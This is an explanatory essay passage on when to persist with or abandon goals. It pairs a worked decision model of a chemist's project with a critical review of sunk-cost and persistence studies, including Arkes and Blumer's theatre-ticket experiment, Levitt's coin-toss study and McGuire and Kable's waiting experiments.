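We can compare two such rules using the chemist's project. As before, the compound has an even chance of being possible, and if it is, success comes at a rate of 0.1 a month. Success is worth 100, and each month of work subtracts 2 from the total. Under the *fixed-period* rule, she works for 14 months unless she succeeds sooner, and ignores everything else. This rule is worth 16.1 on average.

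Now suppose that if the compound is impossible, she will find proof of this, also at a rate of 0.1 a month. A month with neither success nor proof is then equally likely whether or not the compound is possible, so her belief should stay at 0.5 until she finds one or the other. Each month of work has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 3, and the project lasts ten months on average. An agent who responds perfectly to the evidence will therefore keep working until she succeeds or finds proof, and the project is worth 30 to her.

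Under the *recalculating* rule, the chemist treats each month without success as a setback and estimates her chances again. She always recognizes a proof. Otherwise her estimates vary around the correct figure of 0.5 in a bell-shaped curve, and she gives up for good if one falls below 0.2. Let h be the probability that this happens at a given review, and let k be the cost of each review. A month of work is worth 2.85 on average (slightly less than 3, because the project may end partway through), and the project has a 0.905 chance of still being open at the end of it. The recalculating rule is then worth

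(2.85 − 0.905k) / (1 − 0.905 × (1 − h))

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance of a mistaken stop at each review | Value if reviews are free | Value if each review costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.0 | 25.2 |
| 0.15 | 2.3% | 24.7 | 20.8 |
| 0.20 | 6.7% | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.30 | 15.9% | 12.0 | 10.1 |

If reviews are free, recalculating is better than using the fixed period as long as the chance of a mistaken stop is below about 9%. If each review costs 0.5, that chance must be below about 6%.

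If the chemist's estimate is too high one month, she carries on, as she should, and estimates again the next month, but a single estimate that is too low ends the project. With a 6.7% chance of a mistaken stop at each review, she has a 56% chance of at least one in twelve reviews. Discouragement makes this worse if it lowers all her estimates. If her typical error is 0.15, being 0.15 too pessimistic on average raises the chance of a mistaken stop at each review from 2.3% to 15.9%.

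She can correct for this without believing anything the evidence does not support. Suppose her typical error is 0.20, and she decides to stop only if an estimate falls below 0.1. The chance of a mistaken stop falls from 6.7% to 2.3%, and the project's value rises from 18.3 to 24.7. She requires more evidence before she quits, as Morton and Paul recommend, but she does so because she knows how unreliable her estimates are. In a project where her chances really did decline slowly, the lower limit would also make her continue too long, so she would have to balance the two mistakes.

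The fixed period does best when the agent learns nothing from setbacks that she could not have allowed for at the start. If no proof of impossibility can ever turn up, an agent who recalculates perfectly will also stop after 14 months and get the same value, 16.1. She will do worse than the fixed period if her reviews take anything away from that value or if she makes errors. For example, a one in ten chance each month of stopping by mistake reduces the value to 11.6, even if the reviews themselves take nothing away.

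A third rule is to ignore ordinary setbacks but stop on finding proof that the goal is impossible, as an agent with one of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals would. When proof comes at a rate of 0.1 a month, this rule is worth the full 30 without any reviews. But at 0.02 a month, an agent working on an impossible compound will go on for fifty months on average, and the rule is worth −10. Adding a deadline of about 17 months raises the rule's value to 18.3, which is better than the fixed period alone.

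The deadline does not have to be exact. In the original example, planning to stop at 6 or 24 months instead of 14 reduced the value of the project by only about a quarter. A badly mistaken starting belief does more damage. If the compound had only a 0.2 chance of being possible, committing to 14 months would be worth −10.2, and an agent who refused to review the decision would lose more by persisting than by quitting on the first day.

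## Do people give up too late or too early?

The chemist might abandon a compound she could have made after a run of bad luck, or keep working on one she can't make because she has already spent so much on laboratory work. To tell which mistake people tend to make, researchers need to know what the best choice would have been. They can calculate that in a game with known odds, but rarely for a career or a marriage, so much of the evidence comes from small decisions.

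### Theatre tickets and radar planes

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, reported a field experiment on whether people use something more because they paid more for it. They studied the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater in 1982. After each person asked, the seller charged either the normal price of $15 or, supposedly as part of a promotion, $2 or $7 less. The order of the prices was random. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used.

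| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Because prices were assigned at random, the three groups should have enjoyed the plays equally. But people who paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets on average than the others in the first half of the season. Arkes and Blumer concluded that the larger sunk cost increased attendance for about six months and then stopped having an effect.

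The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The differences in the first half of the season are significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the opposite direction. When Arkes and Blumer analysed the prices and both halves of the season together, the only significant difference was between the two halves. Buyers who saved $7 came about as often as those who saved $2, despite having paid $5 less. The promotion may also have made some buyers suspect that the plays were not very good.

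The groups were also small. By comparison, Olivola (2018) had at least 150 people in each condition of eight sunk-cost experiments, and 6,076 in all. But those participants responded to scenarios online, so we can't infer from their answers whether theatregoers would behave the same way again.

Arkes and Blumer also used scenarios. In one, students were asked to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, and then noticed that both were on the same weekend. They could not return or sell either ticket, and they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Even so, 33 of the 61 students chose Michigan. This is good evidence that past costs affect what people say they would do, because the scenario specifies which trip they would enjoy more.

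A better-known scenario is harder to interpret. An airline president has a $10 million project to build a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money. In a version where the company had not yet started the project, only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million to build such a plane. Arkes and Blumer worried that a plane costing $1 million in total might sound inferior, so they asked another group about spending $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

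Neither comparison isolates the effect of the sunk cost. In the original story, another $1 million buys a $10 million plane. In one comparison, $1 million buys a $1 million plane, and in the other, $10 million buys a $10 million plane. Someone who ignored past spending could still think the original offer was a better bargain, just as one more bridge span is worth more to a town that already has three. A fairer test would offer the students a plane that somebody else had nearly finished and then given to them.

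In another version, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who had not. People may therefore continue partly because they have become more optimistic. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision or followed from it.

### Why past costs might weigh on people

Arkes and Blumer discuss an explanation from the economist Richard Thaler, which uses prospect theory. A man wins a ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. On the day of the game, there is a blizzard. The winner decides to stay at home, but his friend wants to go.

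Suppose that each of them values a loss of d dollars at −2√d, the curve used earlier for falling short of a goal. Enduring the blizzard is like losing $4, so by itself it has a value of −4. Let the game be worth 4, so that the winner is indifferent about going. If his friend stays at home, he has lost $12, which has a value of −2√12, or about −6.9. If he goes, he adds the blizzard to that loss and gains the game:

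4 − 2√(12 + 4) = −4

So he goes. The blizzard makes him only 1.1 worse off, because each further loss hurts less than the one before. This holds only if he counts the ticket and the blizzard as one loss. If he treated the ticket as a separate loss, he would be as indifferent as the winner.

Arkes and Blumer also think people don't want to appear wasteful, and stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. They cite a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which business students who felt responsible for an investment put more money into it when it had failed than when it had succeeded. Doody's account of sunk costs, in which people want a good story about their past choices, would predict this too.

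The reference entry *Sunk cost fallacy* cites a 2018 study in which mice, rats and humans were all sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward. If animals behave the same way as people, a wish to seem prudent or to have a good story is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The entry also cites evidence that a capacity for reflection can reduce the effect. Having taken economics courses made no difference among Arkes and Blumer's students.

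People spend time as well as money on their goals. One idea is that they would be more likely to keep pursuing a goal because of the time they had already spent on it if they tracked time the way they track money, but Petrov et al. found no support for this.

### Staying with a poor option

People might also persist for too long for reasons other than what they have already put in. Science News' *This new year, maybe resolve to quit* describes an online game that the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and his team gave to more than 3,500 people. Each player had 100 chances to press a coloured button, which sometimes gave a point. Some colours gave points more often than others, but the players did not know which. They could ask for a new colour at any time, but could not go back to an old one.

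A simpler version shows how quickly a player may need to move on. Suppose that half the colours pay on 80% of presses, the other half pay on 20%, and switching is free. A new colour has an even chance of being a good one. After one press without a point, that chance falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The player should switch at once, since a new colour would have a 0.5 chance of succeeding. More generally, she should switch as soon as a colour has failed more often than it has succeeded.

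Dubey's team calculated the best strategy for their game and found that players stayed with a colour well past the optimal point. The players also tried relatively few colours before settling on one. The sample is large and the team knew the odds, so this is stronger evidence of quitting too late than the theatre experiment. But the players had little at stake, and another option was always available. They also could not return to an earlier colour, so the game is weak evidence about goals people can set aside and resume later.

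A 2024 study covered by Science News compared 30 people without brain damage to 23 with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. In a fishing game, each player tried to fill a net with one kind of seafood and could switch to another only by starting again. When another kind had become clearly better, players without brain damage were slower to switch than those with damage, so they were less likely to win.

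The brain-damaged players' advantage did not extend to ordinary life. According to Eleanor Holton, a neuroscientist who commented on the research, people with this damage can struggle to hold down a job. A tendency to persist may therefore be a disadvantage in a fishing game but useful elsewhere, as commitment was for some of the agents in Tileworld. The study does not establish this, since the damage may affect work in other ways.

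### Waiting when the delay is unknown

In the button and fishing games, people tended to persist too long. *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (McGuire and Kable, 2011) tested whether people persist more when persistence pays. The participants were 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall, who each had ten minutes to earn money. Each time a light came on, they could wait until it went out and receive 15 cents, or give up at any time, take 1 cent and start again after a two-second pause.

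For half of the participants, the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds. Someone who has waited 8 seconds should keep waiting, because the reward must arrive within the next 4. For the others, a quarter of the delays were under 0.8 seconds and half were under 3.6, but a quarter were between 15.9 and 90. The longer someone in this group has waited, the longer she should expect to keep waiting, so each moment without the reward is bad news, like each of the chemist's failed experiments.

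Consider a policy of giving up after t seconds. Let p be the chance that the reward comes by then, and τ the average delay when it does. Over 600 seconds, the policy earns, in dollars,

600 × (0.15p + 0.01(1 − p)) / (τp + t(1 − p) + 2)

The numerator in the fraction is the average payment per attempt, and the denominator is the average time it takes. Applying the formula to both sets of delays gives these approximate earnings:

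| Gives up after | Delays spread evenly up to 12 seconds | Mostly short delays, some very long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 seconds | $5.20 | $11.40 |
| 6 seconds | $7.40 | $10.20 |
| Never | $11.25 | $6.00 |

The participants did not know the delays in advance, but they adjusted to them. The median willingness to wait was 9.7 seconds when patience earned more money and 3.3 seconds when it did not, on a scale that counts any wait of more than 11 seconds as 11. The two groups began to diverge within about a minute. Median earnings were $10.69 in the patient condition, about 95% of the best possible amount, but only $7.29 in the other, about 65%.

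The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a participant could earn the maximum by leaving the cursor where it was. The difference between the groups is better evidence that people adjust. We can't tell from the second group's low earnings alone which mistake people made, since the table shows that quitting at once and waiting too long both lower earnings. Some long waits may also have been sensible early on, because a participant who quits learns only that the delay was longer than she waited. She has to sit through a few long delays to find out how long they are.

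Later experiments support the main finding. *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* matched the rewards available in the two conditions and again found that people waited longer when waiting was worthwhile. McGuire and Kable (2015) found the same in *Medial prefrontal cortical activity reflects dynamic re-evaluation during voluntary persistence*. According to *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence*, people recalibrate quickly in a new environment but differ considerably in how long they wait and how flexibly they adjust.

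People also respond to what they could be doing instead. In a 50-participant experiment reported in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, people waited less when they were earning money at a higher rate. They adjusted in the right direction, because each second of waiting then meant giving up more money.

### Letting a coin decide

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to leave their jobs, but the economist Steven Levitt found a way to influence people who could not decide. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website he set up in 2013 where visitors could toss a virtual coin about a choice they were struggling with. Heads generally meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. He analysed 22,511 tosses and sent participants surveys two and six months later. He also surveyed friends or relatives whom some participants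 had named.

Across all questions with a clear status quo, getting heads in the coin toss made people about 25 percentage points more likely to report a change after two months. For important questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, the difference was only 11 points. After six months, people who had made an important change rated their happiness about one point higher on a ten-point scale than those who had not. But the two groups may also have differed in many other ways.

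To deal with this problem, Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they went on to do. His estimate of the effect of a change is

difference in average happiness / difference in the share who changed

For important decisions at six months, the denominator is 0.112 and the estimate is 2.15 points (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 3.4), which implies that the two groups' happiness differed by about 0.24 points. Levitt found no clear effect on happiness at two months, or for minor decisions at either time.

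If people who could not decide were weighing their options correctly, those on the margin should have been about equally happy with either choice. Levitt therefore suggests that people may be too cautious about major changes. The estimate applies only to people whose decision the coin actually changed, and it assumes that the coin affected their happiness only by changing that decision. Because the calculation divides by 0.112, if getting heads had made people 0.1 points happier regardless of what they decided, the estimate would be about 0.9 points too high.

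Most of the participants had heard of the site through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to let a coin influence their lives. Levitt replies that if they had simply been putting off obvious improvements, the benefits should have appeared within two months.

His reply does not solve a more basic selection problem. People who had already left a good job or relationship too soon would not have come to the site to ask whether to leave it. The study could therefore find people who had stayed too long, but it was poorly suited to finding those who had given up too early.

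Many participants also never answered the surveys. In *Heads or Tails*, an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) used reports from the friends and relatives to check whether this affected the results. Participants who had followed the coin were more likely to respond, which he estimated might account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. But he found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to answer. Friends and relatives saw a similar difference in happiness between those who changed and those who did not, but there were too few of them to check the estimate based on the coin itself. Levitt called his results "merely suggestive".

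A change can also mean taking up a goal rather than giving one up, since the important questions included whether to have a child, propose marriage or start a business. Decisions about leaving a job or a partner made up just under half of the tosses on important questions. The estimated gains at six months were 5.2 points for leaving a job (confidence interval about 0.7 to 9.7) and 2.7 points for leaving a partner (about 0.2 to 5.2). These intervals are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to an implausibly large one.

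### Letting go and finding something else

Psychologists have also studied what happens to people after they give up. Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues distinguish *disengagement*, withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal, from *reengagement*, finding and pursuing a new one. The pianist Ines could do one without the other. She might stop hoping for a solo career but find nothing to replace it, or start composing while still wishing she were on stage as a soloist.

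Giving up a goal can take months or years. Researchers use the term *inaction crisis* for when someone has decided to drop a goal but keeps questioning the decision. Science News describes surveys in which more than 500 students over nine months, and more than 400 other people over three months, reported on a long-term goal they were abandoning. People who were quitting mainly because of pressure from others tended to get stuck in an inaction crisis more than people who felt the goal no longer suited them.

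This does not show that outside pressure causes the crisis. People may need more pressure to drop goals they still have good reason to keep, and in that case their doubts would be reasonable. Everyone surveyed was already giving something up, so we cannot use the surveys to judge whether giving up was the right choice.

The same difficulty affects any finding that people who let go of goals are happier. Suppose that 100 people have attractive alternatives to their present goal and 100 do not. Those with alternatives have a well-being of 8 whether or not they quit, and 80 of them quit. The others have a well-being of 5 whatever they do, and 20 of them quit. The average for those who quit is then

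(80 × 8 + 20 × 5)/100 = 7.4

and the average for those who persist is 5.6. Quitting seems to add 1.8 points, although it made no difference to anyone. Even if it had made every quitter one point worse off, they would still be happier on average than those who persisted. The causation can also run the other way, if people who are already content find it easier to let go.

In Levitt's data, people who had made a change of any kind were 0.45 points happier after two months than those who had not. But when he used the coin to estimate the causal effect of changing, he found an increase of only 0.04 points.

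Even a real effect on well-being would not settle whether people give up too late or too early. Someone can feel better because she stopped wanting a goal she could still have reached, as in the case of Ines and the surgery, and a satisfaction survey does not measure that loss.

### Persisting until the cost changes

People who plan to persist could make the opposite mistake and carry on no matter what. *Nothing Will Stop Me?* (Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues, 2017) studied this with *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "if this happens, then I will do that". For example, someone who wants to stay fit might plan to go running whenever she gets home in the evening. Such plans help people reach their goals, partly by making the action more automatic. The study looked at whether people with such plans could still show *flexible tenacity*, meaning that they accept bearable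 costs but back off from excessive ones.

In their experiments, participants saw a coloured card and had to choose another of the same colour as quickly as possible. One of the two correct cards appeared 150 milliseconds before the rest, so choosing it was the fastest response, but anyone who chose it was punished. In one experiment, with 40 students, the punishment was a burst of unpleasant noise. In another it was annoying extra effort, and in a third it was a loss of money. Some participants made an if-then plan to respond quickly, while others only said they intended to.

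When the punishment was noise or effort, people with a plan kept choosing the early card, while those with only an intention chose it less often over time. When the punishment was losing money, both groups chose it less often. The group with a plan cut back more and also became less committed to the goal.

This suggests that people with a plan can still take costs into account. But Legrand and colleagues compared different kinds of cost, not different amounts of the same one, so the experiments don't show how high a cost must be before people stop. All the participants were women at one university, and the task lasted minutes. Legrand and colleagues also didn't calculate the best point to give up, so the experiments can't show whether either group gave up too early or too late.

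### Which mistakes are well established

The strongest evidence that people quit too late covers only two kinds of situation. When people choose between known options, as in the ski trip, they can pick the one they expect to enjoy less because they paid more for it. When they can easily replace a poor option but don't know how good the next will be, as in the button game, they tend to stay with it too long. The theatre experiment and the coin tosses suggest that people make similar mistakes outside the laboratory, but neither establishes how often.

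There is also good evidence that people adjust their persistence in the right direction, rather than simply persisting too much. They wait less when waiting is less productive and back off when persisting requires more of them, though they often fall short of the best policy.

Researchers have tested whether people quit too early less thoroughly than whether they quit too late. Someone who abandons a good project rarely finds out what she has lost, so her mistake may never be recorded. Many of the experiments also leave out the conditions that should make early quitting most likely, such as repeated rejection and reasons to doubt one's own talent. Evidence that people press a button that gives poor rewards too many times therefore doesn't show that a novelist should stop writing after ten rejections.
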